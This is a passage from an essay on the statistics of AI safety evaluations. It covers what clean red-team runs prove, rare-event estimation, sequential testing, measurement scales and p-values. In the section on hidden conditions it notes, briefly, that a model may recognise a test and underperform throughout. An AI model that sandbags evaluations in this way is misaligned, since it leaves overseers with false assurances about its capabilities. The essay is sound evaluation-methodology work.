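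A clean sheet from a model whose true rate is p is what Kaur calls a false certification. Its probability is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

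Dividing one by any of these percentages gives the likelihood ratio for strict absence. Kaur treats zero successes as uninformative whenever the percentage is above about 5, which is too harsh. With 2,100 prompts and a harm rate of 0.1 percent, the percentage is 12.2, so zero successes favour strict absence over that harm rate by a factor of 8.2, and favour half that harm rate over it by a factor of 2.9. This is some evidence, though it may be too little for certification.

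### The rate below which testing is not feasible

The number of trials needed grows in proportion to 1/p, so any limit on trials sets a lowest rate that evaluators can test for. Kaur sets the limit at 100,000 independent trials and requires only that zero successes be twice as likely under half the tested rate as under the tested rate itself. The lowest testable rate is then about one in 72,000. Kaur proves that no benchmark within the limit can meet this standard for lower rates, however varied its prompts, and recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence for those rates. Kaur does not claim that any particular category, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare.

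The boundary depends on how many attempts evaluators can run. Running a hundred thousand short prompts may be feasible, but AISI allows 100 million tokens for each attempt on a cyber range, so the same number of attempts there would take ten trillion tokens. With only ten attempts, the boundary is at a success rate of about 13 percent. It also depends on what counts as a success. If graders count partial progress towards a harmful output, the measured rate goes up and fewer trials are needed, but the result is then a claim about partial progress.

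Better elicitation can help more than a larger sample. If a technique makes a capable model succeed ten times as often, without causing false alarms, evaluators need about a tenth as many attempts. Kaur calculates that one red-teaming campaign that finds nothing provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1 percent, if the campaign has a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.1.

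Kaur also says that a method would overturn the boundary if the number of samples it needs grows more slowly than 1/p. Several groups are working on ways to estimate rare outputs with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, in which researchers draw outputs from an altered model that produces harmful ones more often, then weight each output by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. For example, if the altered model produces a harmful answer with probability 1/100 and the original with probability 1/1,000,000, each such answer counts as 1/10,000 of a hit. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, need no altered model. They repeatedly shift sampling towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event, and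 found this more efficient than ordinary sampling.

These methods don't contradict Kaur's proof, which covers only approximately independent trials at a fixed rate, but they weaken the advice to give up on direct testing below the boundary. They need more access to the model than running a list of prompts does. Importance sampling requires the probability of each output under both the original and altered models, and a poor choice of altered model can make the estimate unreliable. Training a model to predict which partial answers will lead to a rare event requires examples of that event, which ordinary sampling produces only about once every 1/p runs (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026).

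### Whether a null result says nothing "whatever n is"

Kaur gives a null result a likelihood ratio of about 1 "whatever n is" when the question is whether any elicitation could get a model to produce a harmful output.

This is wrong for a fixed success rate p, because the ratio stays near 1 only while np is small, where n is the number of attempts. At p = 0.1 percent, the ratio is 1.05 after 50 failures, 1.7 after 520 and about 149 after 5,000. Kaur's own table contains the same numbers as false-certification probabilities.

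The statement is easier to defend if "capable" covers every success rate above zero, because for any n, some rates are so low that n failures barely count against them. Evaluators can still rule out higher rates. Kaur's wording also allows for a capability that appears only under some other elicitation. If the evaluators' prompts never bring it out, p is exactly zero in their test, and the ratio is 1 for every n. Evaluators usually don't know whether this is the case, which limits how much they can learn from repeating the test.

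### A clean sheet and a single harmful output

People often assume that one harmful output outweighs any number of harmless ones. This is true if the claim is strict absence, because a genuine success refutes that claim and more failures can't restore it. Kaur instead asks how strongly each result distinguishes a harm rate of p from a rate of p/2.

A run with no harmful outputs and a run with exactly one are equally strong evidence when p is about ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)], which is 0.13 percent for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. The run with none is stronger evidence than the run with one at higher values of p, and weaker at lower values. The table gives the evidence in bits, with positive numbers favouring the lower rate.

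| Elevated rate p | No harmful output in 520 | One harmful output in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +3.78 | +2.77 |
| 0.5% | +1.88 | +0.88 |
| 0.1% | +0.38 | −0.63 |
| 0.01% | +0.04 | −0.96 |
| 0.001% | +0.004 | −0.996 |

Kaur summarises the top of this table as showing that a run with no harmful outputs outweighs a single harmful output, which could mislead. In the first two rows, both results favour the lower rate. A model with a 1 percent rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520, so seeing only one is mildly reassuring. The two results favour different rates, with the clean run as the stronger evidence, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent. In the bottom rows, a single harmful output is almost twice as likely at the higher rate and favours it by that factor, while a clean run is almost no evidence either way.

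### Prompts that resemble one another

Benchmarks often contain many versions of the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so AdvBench's 520 prompts may provide much less information than 520 independent trials. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 give a divisor of 3.4, which reduces AdvBench to the equivalent of about 153 independent prompts. This correction is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly, but under either method the correlation makes zero successes weaker evidence.

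Evaluators also have to be clear about what they are counting. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. It sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts had at least one bad response. Kaur points out that readers can't calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users.

A run of zero successes also provides no evidence about requests unlike those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Real attackers may make different requests than ordinary users do, so this comparison doesn't measure how well the suites represent attacks.

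### Stopping early and testing many capabilities

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat an absence claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. Evaluators may claim practical absence only if they can reject the hypothesis that the success rate is at or above a safety threshold, p₀. After n failures and no successes, the p-value is (1 − p₀)ⁿ. With a threshold of 1 percent, rejecting the hypothesis at the usual 0.05 level takes 299 failures. The burden of proof is therefore on the claim of absence, whereas in the medical trials that Altman and Bland criticised, it was on the claim of a difference.

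Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, based on a method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Evaluators recalculate a likelihood ratio after every attempt and stop when it crosses a boundary they set in advance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the test gives the same guarantees with up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average when the capability is truly absent.

That saving can't apply to a model that never succeeds when the comparison is with the smallest adequate fixed test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the average number of failures needed to certify such a model, even if evaluators decide as they go when to stop. For one task with a threshold of 1 percent and an error rate of 5 percent, the bound is 298.1 failures, compared with 299 for the fixed test.

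Sequential testing can require far fewer attempts than a larger fixed test that tolerates some successes. Suppose evaluators want a model with a true success rate of 0.5 percent to have an 80 percent chance of passing at the 1 percent threshold. A fixed test then needs about 1,900 attempts, while a sequential test for the same two rates can stop after about 550 straight failures. The evaluators choose the 0.5 percent rate themselves. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on assisted and automated driving, describes one published way of choosing this second rate as arbitrary, even though the choice strongly affects how much testing is required.

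A developer who tests many capabilities has more chances to wrongly claim that one is absent. As one remedy, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For ten capabilities at a 1 percent success-rate threshold, the correction raises the number of failures required for each capability from 299 to 528.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that the same correction could hide real risks in studies of whether AI helps people cause harm. Those studies usually start from the hypothesis that the model makes no difference, so a stricter test makes danger harder to detect. They want studies large enough to have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a non-significant result would then favour no effect over an effect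 of that size by a factor of 19, compared with about 1 in the octreotide trial. They also recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers must show that any effect falls within limits they set beforehand.

### Tasks with many steps

A complete attack may be so hard that evaluators expect even a fairly capable model to fail every time. They can instead divide the attack into milestones and start the model from a prepared state at each one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask what zero successes on the milestones imply for an attacker who can try many times. The answer depends heavily on whether the attacker keeps any progress after a failure.

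In their example, the model fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. At 97.5 percent confidence, the worst case consistent with these results is a success rate of about 8.8 percent on every milestone. A model with that rate would pass all four in a row about once in 17,000 tries. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, these results put the chance of completing the attack below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the attacker keeps each milestone already passed, the chance stays below 1 percent for only ten attempts.

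These figures assume that an attacker's success rate at any point in a real campaign, whatever has happened before, is no higher than the rate measured from the prepared states. Matching the average rate across campaigns isn't enough. Suppose a hidden condition holds in one campaign out of ten, and the model passes every milestone when it holds and none otherwise. The model then passes each milestone in 10 percent of campaigns, and it also passes two in a row in 10 percent of them, rather than the 1 percent that independence would suggest.

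### The limit that repetition cannot pass

A hidden condition can also affect an entire evaluation. The tools may be disconnected, the grader may reject correct answers, or the model may recognise the test and underperform throughout. Let w be the probability that, if the model has the capability, the set-up hides it in every attempt. Otherwise the model succeeds at rate p as before. A capable model then fails all n attempts with probability w + (1 − w)(1 − p)ⁿ, and the likelihood ratio is

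1 / [w + (1 − w)(1 − p)ⁿ].

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero while w stays constant, so the ratio approaches 1/w and never exceeds it. With w = 0.1 and p = 0.1, the 50 failures that seemed to favour absence by a factor of 194 favour it by a factor of only about 9.6.

| Chance w that the set-up hides the capability | 10 failures | 20 failures | 50 failures | 100 failures | Limit |
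|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 194 | 37,649 | none |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 66 | 99.7 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The value of w hardly matters in small evaluations. Reviewers who put it at 0.01 and 0.1 get nearly the same ratio after ten failures, but after a hundred their ratios differ by a factor of ten, and further attempts won't close the gap. If w is 0.1, doubling the evaluation from 50 attempts to 100 raises the ratio from 9.6 to 10, while halving w to 0.05 with the original 50 attempts raises it to 18. At that point evaluators learn more by checking the tools and the grader, or by running a positive control, than by repeating the test.

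Kaur uses information theory to derive a similar limit for a model that adopts a single strategy for the whole test.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how testing could show that software meets a common aircraft requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Failure is the dangerous event here, so a test without a failure corresponds to a capability test without a success. They calculate that if we start with no opinion about the failure rate and the software runs for some period without failing, it has a 50% chance of running for at least as long again. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Anyone who claims a million hours after testing for only a thousand must be relying mostly on what they believed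 before the test.

Computing later became cheap enough for much longer tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the equipment that runs the tests and judges the results is trustworthy. Here, w represents such doubts. In their 1993 article, they had already suggested estimating the probability that an assumption holds and conservatively treating the system as failed whenever it doesn't. In the retrospective, they also reject the idea, which some readers had attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to all software. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, just as 1/w depends on the particular evaluation.

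Using several different set-ups raises the limit, but by less if they share flaws. If two set-ups each have a 10 percent chance of hiding the capability, and their flaws are independent, both hide it only 1 percent of the time and the limit rises from 10 to 100. But independence is hard to achieve. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs. Reliability improved by much less than it would have if the failures had been independent, partly because some inputs were hard for every team. Two evaluation teams could similarly use different prompts and tools but still share a flaw, such as the model recognising both tests. If a shared flaw accounts for half of each set-up's 10 percent, the limit is only about 19.

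## Measurement scales and their zero points

Adding a second, independent set-up raised the highest possible likelihood ratio from 10 to 100, a tenfold increase. In bits of evidence, the same limit only doubled, from 3.3 to 6.6. Both calculations are correct, but they can't both show how much stronger the evidence could become. To choose between them, or to reject both, we need to know when numbers measure a quantity and when they only rank things.

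### How numbers represent a quantity

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensations, such as the loudness of a sound. The committee debated for seven years without reaching agreement, mainly because its members had different ideas of what measurement is. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens tried to resolve the dispute in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and classified scales by what their rules allow us to do with the numbers.

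Other researchers developed a mathematical account called representational measurement theory. Its standard work is *Foundations of Measurement*, whose first volume David Krantz and three colleagues published in 1971. According to this theory, numbers measure a quantity if relations among the numbers match relations among the things measured. *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, by the statistician David Hand (1996), illustrates this with rigid rods. We can lay two rods side by side and give the longer one the larger number. We can also lay two rods end to end, find a third that matches their combined length, and choose the numbers so that the third rod's number is the sum of the other two. Whatever we then conclude by comparing or adding the numbers is also true of the rods.

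Inches and centimetres represent the rods equally well. Hand also describes joining two rods at a right angle and treating the rod that closes the triangle as their sum, so that rods of 3 and 4 feet combine to make a rod of 5 feet. Addition still works if we give each rod the square of its usual number, because 9 + 16 = 25. Statisticians do the same thing when they add variances. The right numbers therefore depend on which physical operation we want addition to represent.

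### What each type of scale allows

A permissible transformation is a change to the numbers that keeps every relation they are meant to represent, such as converting inches to centimetres. Stevens used these transformations to distinguish four types of scale. On the simplest, the nominal scale, the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, so we can swap them freely.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers means anything. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which, and any other ten increasing numbers would work as well. This makes averages unreliable. *On Measurement Scales* (Cristian Larroulet Philippi, 2021) compares a group of minerals with hardnesses 2, 3 and 4 with a group of three minerals of hardness 3. Both groups average 3, but replacing each number x with 2ˣ, which keeps the order, changes the averages to 9.3 and 8. *Measurement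 and Meaning in Biology* (Houle, Pélabon and colleagues, 2011) describes a real case of this mistake, in which conservation researchers built an index of concern for Canadian land birds by averaging ordinal scores for abundance, range and population decline.

An interval scale also gives meaning to differences. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, so we may multiply every number by a positive constant and add another constant, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. If the temperature rises from 8 to 10 °C in one hour and to 11 °C in the next, it rises twice as fast in the first hour. This is also true in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 46.4, 50 and 51.8. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 °F.

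A ratio scale has a fixed zero, so ratios are meaningful too. The only permissible transformation is multiplication by a positive constant. A rod that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

Houle and colleagues list several further types of scale, including the log-interval scale. Biologists often measure an animal's size by its length, area or volume, whichever is convenient, which treats powers of a measurement as interchangeable and so gives a scale of this type. Suppose one pair of animals has lengths of 5 and 1, and another pair has lengths of 10 and 7. The first pair differs more, whether we compare ratios (5 against 1.43) or differences (4 against 3). If we square the lengths to get areas, the first pair still has the larger ratio (25 against 2.04), but the second pair now has the larger difference (51 against 24), so only the comparison of ratios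 holds on both measures.

A signed ratio scale allows negative numbers, and the sign shows a direction. An example is the length of a structure on the left side of an animal's body minus its length on the right. This type of scale is a natural candidate for measuring evidence, which can favour either of two hypotheses.

| Scale type | Example | Meaningful comparisons | Permissible replacements for x (a is positive) |
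|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Mohs hardness | Order | Any that keep the order |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Order, differences | ax + b |
| Log-interval | Body size | Order, ratios | axᵇ, with b positive |
| Ratio | Length | Order, differences, ratios | ax |
| Signed ratio | Left–right asymmetry | Order, differences, ratios, direction | ax |

An impermissible transformation may produce what Vieland and Seok call a rubber scale, on which the unit changes size from place to place. In their example, taking the natural logarithm of Fahrenheit temperatures turns the step from 49 to 50 °F into 0.02 and the step from 99 to 100 °F into 0.01, although the change in temperature is the same.

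Logarithms are still suitable for comparing lengths by ratio. Houle and colleagues point out that equal differences between the logarithms of two lengths always correspond to equal ratios between the lengths. The same difference in logarithms can correspond to a small or large difference in length, though, depending on how long the rods are.

A rubber unit can also lead to a bad decision. Houle and colleagues imagine an animal looking for food among equally common rich and poor patches, where a rich patch holds twice as much as a poor one. The animal finds an amount x and can't tell which kind of patch it is in. A patch of the other kind would hold either 2x or x/2. Treating these as equally likely gives an average of 1.25x, which wrongly suggests that the animal should always move on. If the patches hold one and two units of food, moving from poor to rich gains one unit and moving from rich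 to poor loses one, so the average gain is zero. The calculation fails because x is one unit when the animal starts in a poor patch and two when it starts in a rich one.

### Risk levels, capability indexes and task lengths

The risk levels in developers' safety frameworks are ordinal. Suppose a developer numbers its levels from 1 to 4. One model is at level 3 for both biology and cybersecurity, and another is at level 2 for biology and level 4 for cybersecurity. Both models average 3. If the developer had numbered the levels 1, 2, 3 and 10, the second model would have the higher average. If it had numbered them 1, 2, 9 and 10, the first model would. Nothing in the definition of such levels makes one numbering better than another.

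Even a score out of 100 may support only a ranking. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to score how well language models resist requests for dangerous help and how usable their harmful answers are. Compared with three human experts, the judge scored 23.8 points too high on the first measure and 18.4 too high on the second. The paper therefore uses the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. Even the ranking is approximate, because the judge's rank correlations with the experts were only 0.78 and 0.63. If the judge had overstated every score by the same amount, its ranking would have matched the experts' perfectly and the differences between models would also have been right.

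The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is designed as an interval scale. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, a model with capability C has an expected score on a benchmark of

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. Only the gap between C and D affects the score, so the index has no built-in zero. Its unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every C and D while halving every α would give the same scores. Epoch AI fixes both by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100.

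If Epoch AI had placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 and GPT-5 at 100, instead of at 130 and 150, a model now at 140 would be at 50. GPT-5's 15 percent higher score therefore doesn't mean that it is 15 percent more capable. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute values mean nothing by themselves, but that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That depends on the formula being right, since a different rising curve could keep the models in the same order but space them differently.

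The formula also shows that a large gain in capability can leave a test score at zero. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. If a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from about 25 to 72 percent. The same 10-point gain from 100 to 110 raises the expected score only from about 0.007 to 0.06 percent, and most tests would record zero both times. Epoch AI treats any score below 0.1 percent as 0.1 percent, and includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent.

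Task length is on a ratio scale. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its test set-up, would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. A 32-minute task is twice as long as a 16-minute one whether we count in minutes or hours, so it makes sense for AISI to report how quickly this length doubles. In February 2026, it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

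A model that can handle 32-minute tasks isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that can handle 16-minute tasks. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the task lengths that METR measures in software work. A rise from one hour to two therefore matched about the same gain on the index as a rise from ten hours to twenty, although the second rise is ten times as large in hours. If the index and task length measure the same underlying capability, at most one of them has a unit that represents the same amount of capability across its whole scale.

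### Conventional, natural and absolute zeros

The zero of the Celsius scale is conventional. People agreed to put it at the freezing point of water, and lower temperatures exist. The zero of the Epoch Capabilities Index is also conventional, although Epoch AI chose it only indirectly, through the two anchor models.

Length has a natural zero. No object is shorter than nothing, and nobody needed an experiment or a theory to find that out.

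Stevens wrote that every ratio scale implies an "absolute zero", which would include the zero of length. Vieland and Seok use the term more narrowly, with the Kelvin temperature scale as their model. For them, an absolute zero is a lowest point that follows from the laws governing the quantity, so people have to investigate the quantity to learn whether it has one and where it lies. They concede that an absolute zero differs from a natural zero only in degree.

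A scale can start at a zero that nothing reaches. The fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on get as close to zero as we like, but none of them is zero. Mathematicians call zero the infimum of these fractions. Zero kelvin is likewise a temperature that physicists can approach but not reach.

Measurement textbooks also use "absolute" in an unrelated sense, for a scale on which no transformation is permissible. Probability is the standard example, because a detection probability of 0.9 can't be converted into other units and remain a probability. The Kelvin scale has an absolute zero but isn't absolute in this sense, because its temperatures can be converted into other units. For example, 300 kelvins is 540 degrees on the Rankine scale, which has the same zero but smaller degrees. A p-value is a probability, but that doesn't determine what type of scale it provides when people read it as a measure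 of evidence.

### How temperature acquired an absolute zero

Around 1700 the French physicist Guillaume Amontons studied how the pressure of air falls as it cools. He extrapolated from his measurements to the temperature at which the pressure would be zero, and inferred that nothing could be colder. Later measurements showed that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises by about 36.6 percent of its freezing-point value between 0 and 100 °C. A straight line through those two points reaches zero pressure at about −273 °C.

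The extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight at temperatures nobody had reached, and not everyone accepted that there was a lowest temperature. In 1804 Count Rumford wrote that hot and cold, "like fast and slow, are mere relative terms", and that trying to locate absolute cold on a thermometer was futile. According to lecture notes from NYU, Rumford thought that temperature was the frequency at which molecules vibrate and that they lose no energy by vibrating, which ruled out an absolute zero.

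Two thermometers filled with different fluids can give the same reading at the freezing and boiling points of water but different readings in between, because the fluids expand differently as they warm. In 1848 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a degree that would not depend on the substance used, in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory*. Sadi Carnot had analysed an ideal engine that produces work as heat passes from a hot body to a cold one. He had argued that the work obtained from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, not on the material inside the engine. Thomson defined his degree so that a unit of heat passing down by one degree would yield the same work anywhere on the scale.

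Thomson's first scale had no lowest point. He calculated a limit of −273 °C for the air thermometer, but ChemistryViews' *Lord Kelvin, the Coldest Possible Temperature, and the Age of the Earth* quotes him as saying that this point could not be reached "at any finite temperature, however low". He called the scale "absolute" because its degree was independent of any substance, not because it had a special zero.

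In 1854 Thomson adopted a different definition, which derives zero from the theory of heat engines rather than from an extrapolated line. It is the basis of the modern scale. The ratio of two temperatures is defined as the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat given out by an ideal engine running between them. If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300, the temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3, like 400 and 300 kelvins. If it turned all the heat into work and gave none out, the colder temperature would be zero.

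In modern terms, Thomson's first temperature scale is a logarithm of his second. Cooling something from 400 to 200 kelvins and cooling it from 200 to 100 are equal steps on the first scale, and since a temperature can be halved indefinitely, that scale has no lowest point. Whether a scale had one therefore depended on which unit Thomson chose, even though the physical facts were the same.

Vieland and Seok conclude that the first scale must have been a rubber scale, because the second is the one physicists now accept. That is true if the second scale's degree is the standard, but the first scale's degree was constant by another standard, since it always corresponded to the same amount of work from a unit of heat. The best argument for the second scale, which Vieland and Seok also give, is that the laws of thermodynamics take their simple, familiar form only when temperature is in kelvins.

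Nobody could check either definition directly, because no one can build Carnot's idealised engine. Physicists compared Thomson's calculations with the readings of gas thermometers under conditions close to the ideal, and used each to correct the other. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this epistemic iteration. The kelvin became an official base unit in 1954, but we still can't directly verify that a thermometer follows the scale exactly.

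### Objections to the classification

Researchers in psychology, sociology and medicine routinely average ordinal data, although this breaks textbook rules. Stevens admitted that the practice often leads to useful results.

Larroulet Philippi argues that the textbook rule is too strict because many scales are neither ordinal nor interval. A researcher may know that the gaps between levels are unequal but that no gap is three times as large as another. That rules out many renumberings that an ordinal scale would permit, but it isn't enough to make the scale interval.

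Knowing roughly how the gaps between levels compare in size can settle which of two models has the higher average risk level. Suppose one model is at risk level 2 in two domains, and another is at level 1 in the first and level 4 in the second. If the levels are strictly ordinal, we can't say which model has the higher average. The second does if we number the levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the first does if we number them 1, 9, 10 and 11, which is equally valid. If we also know that every gap between adjacent levels is less than twice as large as any other, the second model has the higher average under every numbering that fits. Moving from level 2 to level 4 crosses two gaps, and each is more than half the size of the gap between levels 1 and 2, so together they are larger than that gap.

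Larroulet Philippi also argues that averages of ordinal data would be worthless as evidence only if a researcher were certain that the gaps between ranks were wildly unequal, and researchers rarely have grounds for that certainty. Friedrich Mohs, who devised the hardness scale, thought its gaps were fairly similar except for the last one, and later measurements largely supported him. The argument challenges the usual sorting of scales into types but does not dispute the mathematics of representational measurement theory.

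Other critics deny that a scale's type should restrict statistical methods at all. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) retells a story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord in which a professor sells shirt numbers to football players. First-year students complain that theirs are too low. The professor objects that the numbers are only labels, but a statistician averages them anyway to test the complaint, arguing that the calculation doesn't depend on where the numbers came from.

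Velleman and Wilkinson add an example from a reception where guests received numbered raffle tickets as they arrived. When ticket 126 won, one guest checked whether it was hers, which treats the number as a label. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. They conclude that scale type depends on the question as well as the data. Houle and colleagues, who defend representational theory, agree, so this is a weaker objection to the theory than it seems. In their view, an animal's length is on a ratio scale if length itself matters, but on a log-interval scale if length is just one of several measures of size.

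In *Measured Inference*, Conor Mayo-Wilson calls the two sides of this dispute "measurement bureaucrats" and "statistical libertarians", and takes a position between them. He imagines a chief executive who asks 50 employees to rate their satisfaction with the company's sexual harassment policies from 1 to 7. The men's average is 3.2, the women's is 2.1, and the difference is statistically significant on a standard test. Mayo-Wilson agrees with the libertarians that the executive may conclude that the men's and women's answers differ. But she probably wants to know about their attitudes, or whether women are more likely to leave, and that requires further assumptions about how the answers relate to those things.

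His second example is from memory research. Suppose recall falls by about 25 percentage points in one group and by about 8 points in another. If recall is a curved function of memory strength, the first group may have lost less strength than the second, such as 0.2 units compared with 0.3. The drops in recall show which group forgot more if recall rises in a straight line with memory strength, but the recall data alone can't establish that it does. Benchmark scores raise the same problem, since two models can gain equally in capability while only one gains much in score.

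A more radical response is operationalism, which defines a quantity by the procedure for measuring it. On this view, intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure, and a model's capability is its benchmark score. Hand thinks this can be useful for prediction even when nobody understands the underlying mechanism. But operationalism removes the gap between score and capability only by definition. As Mayo-Wilson points out about recall rates, a number defined this way is of little interest unless it predicts something beyond the test.

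An operationalist could similarly define the strength of evidence as the likelihood ratio, so that a ratio ten times as large would be ten times the evidence. Another could measure it in bits and find that the evidence had only doubled. Each would be right by definition, but a reviewer could not use either definition to work out how much more confidence the second set-up deserves.

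## P-values as a measure of evidence

P-values are the most commonly used measure of evidence against a hypothesis (Held, *A nomogram for P values*, 2010). If they formed a proper scale of evidence, evaluators could use them to compare null results, but the run of 50 failed attempts shows why such comparisons are difficult.

### The same failures under different hypotheses

When a hypothesis covers a range of success rates, statisticians usually take the highest p-value given by any rate in the range. For the hypothesis that the success rate is at least 10 percent, the highest p-value comes from a rate of exactly 10 percent, so the p-value after 50 failures in 50 attempts is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005.

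| Hypothesis tested | p after 10 failures | p after 50 | p after 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate is at least 10% | 0.35 | 0.005 | below 10⁻²² |
| Success rate is at least 1% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Success rate is at least 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Success rate is zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After 50 failures, an evaluator has strong evidence against the hypothesis that the model succeeds at least 10 percent of the time, but appears to have none against the hypothesis that it succeeds at least 1 percent of the time. If the hypothesis is that the model can't do the task at all, the p-value is 1 after any number of failures, because a model that can't do the task always fails. A single success would change the p-value to 0, the only other possible value.

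The opposite hypothesis, that the success rate is above zero, also has a p-value of 1 in every column, because however often the model fails, some rates above zero are low enough to make that run of failures almost certain. A p-value of 1 therefore can't mean that the data support the tested hypothesis. If it did, the same 50 failures would fully support both a claim and its denial. *p-Value as the Strength of Evidence Measured by Confidence Distribution* (2020) treats p-values as support, but it has to redefine them first.

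When a model fails every trial, the p-value is the probability of the data under the tested success rate, because no outcome is more extreme than zero successes. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (Kager and Meester, 2024) repeats the common objection that p-values depend on the probabilities of outcomes that didn't happen, but that objection doesn't apply here. Dividing 1 by the p-value gives the likelihood ratio for strict absence over the tested rate. This relationship no longer holds if the model succeeds even once.

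### Why p-values fit no type of scale

On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity. But a smaller p-value indicates stronger evidence against the hypothesis, so a p-value of zero is the strongest evidence possible. Vieland's *Absolutely Zero Evidence* describes the p-value scale as "upside down". Researchers can reverse it by using −log p, which is zero when p is 1.

On an interval scale, a unit must mean the same thing everywhere. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (Rovetta, 2026) compares a fall in p from 0.94 to 0.91 with a fall from 0.04 to 0.01. Both falls are 0.03, but the first hardly changes how unusual the data are, while the second makes them four times as unusual. Vieland adds that researchers switch freely between p and −log p. At most one of these can have a constant unit, and nobody has shown that either does.

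That leaves the ordinal scale, which only has to put results in the right order. Vieland says that p-values are ordinal at best, and one of her examples suggests that they aren't even that. Someone tests whether a coin is fair, and it lands heads exactly half the time. The p-value is 1 and −log p is 0, whether there were 2 tosses or 100. Most people would bet more that the coin is fair after 100 tosses, so the p-value ranks the two results equally even though the evidence is stronger in one of them.

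A defender can reply that a p-value measures only evidence against the tested hypothesis, and that neither set of tosses gives any evidence against fairness. Greenland (2023) takes this view in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*. The extra evidence from the longer set of tosses then appears in the p-values of other hypotheses. For "the chance of heads is at least 75 percent", the p-value is 0.44 after one head in two tosses and less than one in ten million after 50 heads in 100. This is a good answer, but it means the p-value for a fair coin can't show how strong the case for a fair coin is. Likewise, the p-value for the hypothesis that a capability is absent can't show how strong the case for its absence is.

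### A narrower claim with more apparent support

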